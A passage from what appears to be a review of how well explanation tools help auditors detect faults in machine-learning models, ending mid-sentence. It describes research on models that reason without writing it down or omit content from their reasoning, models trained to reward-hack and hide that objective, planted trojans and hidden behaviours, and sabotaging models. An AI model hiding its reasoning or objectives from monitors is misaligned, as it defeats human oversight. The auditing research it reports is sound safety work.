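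One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An auditor could still detect that such a model had used a planted hint, because its answer would change. But if the model does the relevant reasoning without writing it down, the text cannot show the auditor how it reached its answer.

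AISI also explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

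## Whether explanations help auditors find faults

Some researchers score the auditor instead of the explanation, because a faithful explanation doesn't always help find a fault and a rough one can be enough. They ask people or AI agents to catch a model's mistakes or find a planted fault, and compare their success with and without an explanation.

A study of whether explanations help has to separate their effect from that of the model's predictions. A team led by Lundberg, who co-wrote the SHAP paper, found that five anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that nobody in that study saw the model's predictions without the explanations, so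 the predictions alone might account for the whole improvement.

How much an explanation helps also depends on whether the auditor already suspects the fault. An auditor who suspects that a lender penalises a district can test this without an explanation, by submitting pairs of applicants who differ only in their address. Explanations are most promising for faults the auditor has not thought to test for, so a study that tells its participants what to look for leaves out the hardest part of the audit.

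### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a weighted sum of the features. One version of the model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because they define the model.

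The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Each practised on ten apartments and was tested on twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

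The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of these apartments was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The result was the same when 750 new participants saw prices cut to a tenth of the original, closer to those in the rest of the country.

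Seeing the weights probably made people worse at correcting the model because it distracted them from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they were introduced to the model, and the weights no longer had this effect. In the fourth, with 800 people, the effect returned, but it essentially disappeared for those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

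These participants were lay people judging one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor looks for weaknesses in the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for such weaknesses when they designed the experiment. They used the model's weights, the same information that hindered the participants, to work out that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They then invented an apartment with extra bathrooms.

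Saliency maps have a similar limitation. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of people in an online study, using heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps helped participants learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. For example, someone who knows that a network responds to a horse's legs still can't tell from that how it will classify a picture with legs and no head.

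### Fraud analysts and placebo explanations

It is better to test explanations on experts doing their own work than on lay people pricing apartments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each payment for risk, and the analysts decide the cases where the model is uncertain. They first worked with the payment data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool for models built from decision trees.

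The analysts became less accurate when they received the score. Their accuracy partly recovered when they also received explanations, but the recovery was not statistically significant, and they remained less accurate with every explainer than with the data alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same three analysts and made it more like the real job. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, as in practice. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. They judged 500 payments under each condition, up from 200 or 300. The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One consisted of randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment time.

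They replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, because some mistakes cost more than others. Under their assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, including card fees and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a genuine $100 payment costs $80, since the customer may pay some other way and will usually come back. The measure, called percent dollar regret, is the total of these losses divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

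| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
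| With random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the real explanations improved their decisions further, and together they slowed the analysts down. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts, however, were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, which had the highest regret of all, compared with 24% with the score alone. They could also tell that something was wrong with the placebos, and rated the information in them much lower. These results are a warning for organisations like those Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, which judged explanations largely by whether experts found them convincing.

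There were only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have blurred the differences between conditions. Neither study tested a full audit, because the analysts judged payments rather than the model. If the model had overrated the risk of every payment from one country, someone comparing several hundred explanations might have noticed, but no column in the table would show it.

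### Planted faults in image models

Researchers can also use planted faults to score an audit. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for auditors who do not know what the spurious feature is. They added artefacts to image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions; concept activation, which measures how much a model responds to a concept that people define with examples; and rankings of the training images that most influenced a decision.

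All three types of explanation were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A heatmap can highlight a blurred background, but an auditor who is not thinking about blur will see a highlighted patch of wall or grass and wonder what is wrong with it. The feature attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that models relied on an artefact they did not use. An auditor would therefore learn little from a heatmap, whether or not it looked suspicious.

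*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a common scale for scoring how well different types of explainer do this. However, the score measures information in the explanations that people may not be able to pick out by eye.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) suggests a reason why explanation tools have so rarely uncovered unknown bugs. Most tools explain a model's behaviour on a particular dataset. If a network misclassifies every picture that contains a certain sticker, but the dataset has no such pictures, the heatmaps can all be correct and still not show the fault.

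Feature synthesis avoids this limitation because it generates new images that strongly activate some part of the network, rather than explaining existing ones. It can therefore, in principle, produce a trigger that the auditor has never seen. To compare the two approaches, Casper's team planted 12 trojans of three types in image models. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. The team tested whether each tool helped people discover the trigger. A preliminary trial of 16 attribution and saliency tools showed how difficult the task was, and the team then tried seven synthesis methods.

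Synthesis is still better suited to revealing trojans whose triggers people can recognise than faults such as the tint that separated the two hospitals' tissue images. The tint has no shape that a synthesised picture could show, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a quirk of the method.

### Language models with something to hide

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, organised a blind audit of a language model. They had trained it to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the language model. The three that succeeded could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. The experiment showed that a thorough audit could uncover a hidden objective, but not how much the explanation tools contributed compared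 with access to the training data.

Teams of people are also hard to assemble, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and ran the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

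They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The milder form of this training used example answers that hid the behaviour, and the stronger form also penalised answers that revealed it.

The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool, which differed between conditions. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

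Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model generates many varied prompts for the technique, and the agent receives all the results at once.

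| Tool, in addition to chat | What it uses | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only the model's outputs. Five others read or changed its internals. These were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into the words they point towards), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and two kinds of steering (which add a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction).

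These white-box tools helped only with some models. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and had been trained only mildly against disclosing it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had learned it from conversations, the rate hardly changed. After the stronger training, agents with white-box tools had an average success rate three to four percentage points lower than agents that could only chat.

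Individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of this model, the chat-only agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8. Explanations are meant to help find unknown faults in this way, by suggesting what to ask about. But with scaffolded prefilling, which uses only the model's outputs, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of the 16.

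The scoring was also generous. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one got full marks, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a real audit. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure how often agents would report faults in a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models, in a smaller test of the audits Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared both of the harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal the sabotage, which made them much easier to catch.

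### Good tools that do not help the agent

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's audits, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Text completion was a useful tool, but agents never tried it in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When agents used prefilling, they tended to start the model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

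Some tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct that was not part of their behaviour, and the agents spent their time investigating it. Other agents received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, and questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. The success rate of agents with summaries fell to 30.9%, although they were much better than chat-only agents at finding one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong.

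The third difficulty was recognising what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

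Measures of explanation quality don't test whether an explanation helps an auditor find a fault. The programming feature would pass a test of faithfulness, because it was active in the model, but it did not lead to a finding. This gap between faithfulness and usefulness may shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models. Better presentation can also help, as it did with the scaffolded tools, which used the same underlying techniques but didn't require the agent to think of good prompts itself.

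### How the fault got into the model

AuditBench's results varied so much with the training method that a tool's success rate may reflect the planted fault as much as the tool. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, the versions showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from differences in how strongly the models expressed it.

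The tools' success still varied greatly from version to version. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on that behaviour alone. Szablewski's team also mixed the quirk into data from the model's original training, which is closer to how real faults arise and often made the quirk harder to detect. They also trained fresh models to imitate the answers of models that already had the quirk, and the tools generally did far worse on the imitators than on the originals.

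The models had only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But its direction casts doubt on earlier successes. Narrow extra training seems to leave conspicuous traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. A tool that detects these traces will look better in tests on models trained this way than in an audit of a model that learned its faults along with everything else.

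### What the outputs already reveal

An explanation tool can also appear to work because the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to rule this out. Its 720 small language models each make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, by following a decision tree that uses one to four of those fields. A third of the models learned to give a true explanation of each decision, a third learned to give a false one that cited other fields, and a third learned only the decisions.

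The auditor, a pair of language models, receives ten inputs with the audited model's decisions, plus the output of one tool. It proposes a rule and uses it to predict the audited model's other decisions.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the auditor can already get from that input, the ten examples and the model's own explanation. If the output adds nothing to these, I is zero and the tool cannot help. If I is 0.005 nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats), the largest possible gain is five percentage points.

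| Available to the auditor besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
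| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The figures are the share of decisions predicted correctly. Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when its explanations were truthful, but made predictions less accurate when they were not. An auditor who cannot tell whether the explanations are truthful would do better with relevance patching. Only gradient methods consistently beat examples without explanations.

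The gain is smaller when measured against a stronger baseline. A simple program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly for models without explanations. This was within three points of relevance patching and better than the sparse autoencoder or circuit tracing.

Relevance patching was much better at identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which is high only if the auditor names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. For models without explanations, F1 was 61.6% with the examples alone, 68.0% for the program that assumed a tree, and 78.4% with relevance patching. Predictions improved less because exact thresholds were hard to recover from ten examples. An auditor who only needs to know whether a lender uses the district would care more about F1.

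The gradient methods succeeded because their scores depended on what the model did with a field. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores. For the logit lens, being part of the rule accounted for about 2% of the variation, while 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had processed the word "colour", which the auditor could already see in the input.

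Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. The agent tried 78 variations in about 25 hours and raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching. The models were small and had artificial rules, but that should have made them easier to audit than real models.

### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation tools on behaviour that nobody planted. A program collects a model's answers to thousands of real users' prompts and flags behaviour that seems odd. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

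In one case, variable names caused the model Gemma 3 27B to misread a line of code. A function called randomNum took two numbers named "max" and "min", and the model wrongly treated "max" as the largest possible result in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

To test the tools, the researchers asked another AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could query an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The researchers determined the right answers by making the edits and checking whether the behaviour changed. The test had 1,294 questions about Gemma and 1,497 about a second model.

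None of the tools helped. The researchers measured performance by the AUC for telling true claims from false ones. In tests with Gemma and various settings, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agents built on the strongest models from three companies gave the same overall result, so the weak agent in AuditBench cannot be the whole reason tools help so little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, draws on work by Karvonen's team when it lists clear gains for auditing agents as an open challenge.

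The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of the edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had natural language autoencoder outputs that explicitly described the feature as the cause. In a model with a planted quirk, the quirk may show up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, so noticing it is a large part of finding the fault. When the word "max" causes a natural mistake, "max" is in the activations but also in the prompt, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that it caused the mistake.

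The agent could read the activations but not intervene on them, because intervening could have let it come close to running the experiment itself. The test therefore leaves out methods such as steering and ablation. It also favours auditors that use only the model's outputs, since editing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour tested. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tools matter most where no such check exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

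*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for reading activations. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes. On the model from the 2025 team audit, agents with this tool found the root of the problem more often than the baselines did, and could do so without the training data. Philipp Dubach, in a commentary on the paper (*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, 2026), gives the success rate as 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. At that rate, an auditor with the tool would still usually miss the fault.

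The tool also helped find a fault nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the language switching, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for five possible explanations. One model's first three guesses included the right cause every time, and the other's did six times out of ten. Results for three other behaviours from the same paper were similar. They conclude that once someone has noticed an odd behaviour, a capable model can usually guess the cause, and the harder task is to work out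 which guess is right. But they tested only four published cases, and researchers may be more likely to publish cases whose causes make sense in hindsight.

Someone still has to notice the behaviour first, and outputs alone have given auditors many leads. The program's search through 4,714 prompts led to more than 1,400 investigations of Gemma, without any access to its internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that found seven out of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once. Auditors can therefore find faults nobody thought to check without using explanations when the behaviour appears in ordinary use, which removes an old argument for explanations in those cases.

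Explanations may help auditors find faults with rare triggers. Karvonen's program ignores any behaviour that occurs in less than 30% of the answers to a prompt, and no search through prompts will find a trojan if none of them contains the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can expose a behaviour without its trigger. An auditor trains the model a little on examples of the suspected behaviour and draws conclusions from how it learns. But the auditor needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, and the paper does not establish how often the method misses a fault or reports one that isn't there.

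## Whether an outsider can check a provider's explanations

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or auditors ran the explanation tools themselves. A rejected loan applicant has to rely on an explanation from the lender, which may not want to help the applicant contest the decision. A provider that controls both the model and the explainer can skew its explanations while leaving its decisions unchanged. Whether an outsider is likely to notice depends mainly on what they are allowed to see and ask.

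### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer, both the company and the doctors who use the tool want it to work, so the company has good reason to provide helpful explanations. A bank and an applicant it has refused want different things. People ask for explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation serves none of these purposes. Someone who consults the same expert for years can learn whether the expert's explanations are reliable, but a loan refusal is usually a single exchange.

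The main argument does not depend on the provider lying. Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason, so a provider can compute every explanation correctly and still choose the one that suits it. The provider decides which explainer to use, with what settings, and with whom to compare the applicant. It also chooses the model. Experiments on public datasets show how much room this leaves:

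- On a credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
- For a typical person in that dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations for a prediction they shared.

A bank's explanation may attribute a rejection to the applicant's income, while the applicant's own expert produces one that attributes it to the district. A judge may then have no objective reason to prefer either, in which case the explanations cannot settle the dispute.

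The diabetes example is weaker evidence than the counterfactuals, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, and their explanations should then differ. A regulator could narrow the provider's choice by prescribing the explainer, its settings and the comparison group in advance. The provider would still choose the model, and someone would have to check that the provider had followed these requirements.

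An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether the provider's explanations have anything to do with its decisions. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing outcomes between groups on data the examiner chooses. Such tests may resemble explanation methods, but the examiner designs and runs them.

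This argument is strongest when the examiner already knows what to test. Explanations can also reveal faults that nobody suspects, but a provider with something to hide is unlikely to supply such explanations.

### Checking explanations against pooled decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study outsiders who cannot query the model at all. Suppose many applicants pool their details, the lender's decisions and its explanations, perhaps with a charity's help. Each explanation again consists of a region R_x around the applicant x and a simple rule g_x that is meant to match the model f's decisions in that region. The group can check one person's explanation against the decisions on everyone else in the region. For example, the lender might tell one applicant that it refuses people from listed districts who earn at most £30,000 and owe at least £10,000. If 3 of the 40 such people in the pool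 got loans, the rule was wrong for 7.5% of them.

The local loss is this error rate for the whole population:

L(x) = Pr( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x )

Here x′ is a random person. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, and the explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ:

L_γ = Pr( L(x) ≥ γ )

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count bad explanations instead of averaging the errors because the average could be the same whether a provider gives a few people terrible explanations or many people mediocre ones.

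A low loss means little if the regions are tiny. An explanation whose region contains only the applicant can never be wrong, but it adds no information beyond the decision. An explanation whose region covers everybody would have to be a simple rule that could replace the model. The framework therefore measures region size separately, using the locality λ, which is the smallest share of the population that falls in any one explanation's region.

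### How much data the check needs

The auditor receives data on n randomly drawn people, including their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. It cannot choose the people or ask further questions. Its estimate is allowed to be off by ε₂ in the share and by a fraction ε₁ in the threshold γ, because no finite sample can distinguish a local loss of exactly γ from one slightly below it.

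The lower bound holds for every auditing procedure and almost every population. For each of them, some model and some explainer with locality λ exist that make the estimate wrong at least one time in three if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the right-hand side grows roughly as 1/λ. A pool of n people contains about n × λ people from the smallest region. If that region covers one person in a million, a pool of 100,000 will probably contain nobody in it except the person who received the explanation.

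Combining weak evidence from many regions may not show an auditor how many of a provider's explanations are bad. Suppose provider A's rules are perfect in half of the regions and wrong for 20% of people in the other half, while provider B's rules are wrong for 10% of people everywhere. If an explanation counts as bad when its rule is wrong for more than 15% of people in its region, half of A's explanations are bad and none of B's are. An auditor who can check each rule on only one other person will find mistakes 10% of the time with either provider, and so cannot tell them apart. Checking two people per region would help, because both would contradict the rule in 2% of A's regions but only 1% of B's.

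Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder cases, in which the auditor learns nothing useful until it has seen on the order of 1/ε people in the same region. The exponent in the bound is slightly below 1 because, in a large pool, some regions will reach that number by chance.

The upper bound comes from a procedure that splits the pool in two and uses one half to check the explanations given to the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

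1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people. With γ and ε₁ both at 10%, the auditor has to distinguish a local loss of 9% from one of 11%, for which the formula allows 1/(0.1 × 0.1)² = 10,000 people in the region. If each region covers at least 1% of the population, a pool of a million people supplies them. The first term is the number of explanations to check, about 100 if the estimated share may be off by ten percentage points.

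Since both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, the feasibility of the check depends largely on the size of the regions. Some are large enough, such as the anchor that Dasgupta and colleagues examined in the Adult data, which applied to 1,690 people in the test set. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit anchors on tables with few features, but they are much more pessimistic about images. A heatmap is specific to one picture, so the rule it implies would hardly work for any other natural image. Even the anchors method builds its regions for pictures from unrealistic composites.

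### Regions in many dimensions

A geometric example shows how quickly regions can shrink. The data are split equally among three spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1, one slightly smaller and one slightly larger. The model answers "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. The task is to explain its answer at a point on the outer sphere using a ball around the point and a flat boundary inside the ball, much as LIME or a gradient would.

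A large ball contains curved pieces of the spheres, so no flat boundary can separate the yeses from the noes. A ball small enough to avoid the curvature contains very little data, because in many dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface is far from any given point. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with d features, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. This limit is a third of the data with two features and about one part in 20,000 with ten. With 20 features, 1/λ is at least 3^19, or about 1.2 billion.

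This figure illustrates scale and is not a proven requirement. The lower bound on the amount of data applies to boxes with a constant answer, like anchors, while the theorem about spheres applies to balls with a flat boundary. The lower bound also contains a small constant (the proof has a factor of 1/2,592), so it guarantees failure only for pools far smaller than 1/λ. Finally, it rules out only procedures that work for every model and explainer, so a procedure could still work for a particular lender.

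SHAP falls outside this framework, so the theorems do not show whether outsiders can check Shapley values. These values were the usual kind of explanation in the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that passing the check is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose an applicant from a listed district earns £15,000 and owes £10,000, and the lender explains that it refuses everyone who earns £15,000 or less and owes £10,000 or more. Under the lender's scorecard, the only such people who could get a loan are those with at least 25 years in the same job, so the rule is almost always right. The explanation would pass the check without revealing that the lender had also deducted 20 points for the applicant's district.

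### When the holder of the model lies

The one-query audit of a linear model assumed that the data scientist was truthful. If the data scientist instead answers every question from an entirely different model, the auditor cannot detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest handing the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

They then consider a data scientist who gives true decisions and false explanations. This could happen when the auditor already holds some genuine decisions and would notice false ones. To check an anchor, the auditor draws n points from inside it, submits them, and compares the share that get the same answer with the precision the data scientist stated. If τ is the true precision and τ̂ the auditor's estimate, then

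Pr( |τ̂ − τ| ≥ Δ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n).

Checking one anchor with an estimate within 0.01 of the truth, at 95% confidence, takes ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. The audit that submits random pairs and uses no explanations takes about 300 pairs to detect, with the same confidence, a feature that affects more than 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects the provider to lie should test pairs instead of checking anchors.

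The comparison is somewhat unfair to anchors, because the inequality allows for the worst case, a precision near 50%. For an anchor with a stated precision of 95%, about 1,800 samples would be enough. If the data scientist claims that an anchor has no exceptions, but more than 1% of its points are exceptions, 299 samples have a 95% chance of refuting the claim. But a successful check shows only that one anchor is true, and a true anchor may contain no information about the feature in question.

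A provider who offers a counterfactual claims that the model gives it a different answer from the original input, and that it is the closest input for which this is true. An auditor can confirm the different answer with one query. To test closeness, the auditor can sample points that are closer to the original. If any of them also gets a different answer from the original, the counterfactual is not the closest, and the auditor repeats the search within that shorter distance. Yadav and colleagues note that verifying closeness can be computationally hard for some kinds of model and that their sampling method will sometimes work badly.

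Having many features is one reason a false counterfactual can be hard to expose by random sampling. Suppose a linear model has 20 features and the false counterfactual is twice as far from the input as the true one. About 1 in 130 points drawn uniformly from the ball around the input, with the false counterfactual on its surface, would expose it. If the false counterfactual is only 10% too far away, fewer than 1 in 100 million would.

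### Why the two theories are compatible

The two theories differ in almost all their assumptions. Under one, a single query can complete an audit, while under the other, even a very large pool of cases may not be enough.

| | One-query audit | Audit of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model respond to this feature? | How many explanations misdescribe the model? |
| Honesty | Decisions and explanations are true | Decisions are true, but explanations may not be |
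| Inputs | The auditor chooses them | Random people from the population |
| Model | Linear, and the auditor knows this | Any yes-or-no classifier |
| Explanation | The exact closest counterfactual | A region with a simple rule |
| Data needed | One query | Roughly 1/λ people |

Yadav and colleagues use explanations as evidence about a model, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg test explanations against the model's decisions. The one-query audit depends on assuming that the provider is honest, but under that assumption there is no reason to check the explanations. If the provider may be dishonest, an auditor cannot conclude anything about the district from a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged. The audit also needs a linear model, because even a true counterfactual describes only one part of a nonlinear model's decision boundary.

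Whether the auditor can choose the inputs matters as much as whether the provider is honest. The formula for checking an anchor does not contain λ, because an auditor who chooses the inputs can place all of them inside the region, however small it is. In the earlier example, checking 100 explanations with 10,000 queries each would take a million queries for any λ. An auditor who cannot choose inputs, and has to wait for random people to fall into a region containing one in 1.2 billion of the population, would need about 12 trillion people.

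The inputs an auditor chooses have to be realistic, which is easier to arrange for loan applicants than for medical images, and the provider has to answer them truthfully. An auditor who is allowed to submit a million queries could also use them to test the model itself, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

### Fuller access for a third party

The only solution Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see is an independent auditor with more access to the model, such as its full specification or its training data. They do not specify what access would be enough. The calculation above suggests that truthful answers to freely chosen queries would already remove the dependence on λ.

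According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner with the source code and training data could check that the provider had implemented its explainer properly and with sensible settings, which would stop the provider from manipulating explanations. The examiner could also retrain the system and produce alternative explanations, but still could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise this examiner, like one who can only submit queries, to test the system directly.

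Companies are likely to resist this much disclosure because their models are valuable trade secrets. Full access during an audit does not guarantee that the company will use the same model afterwards. A customer who receives an explanation a year later has to trust both the auditor's verdict and the company's word that the model has not changed.

### Cryptographic proof of the calculation

When Yadav and colleagues proposed their one-query audit, they suggested zero-knowledge proofs as a way to keep the model secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied such proofs to explanations. Their system lets a customer check that a provider computed a LIME explanation as agreed:

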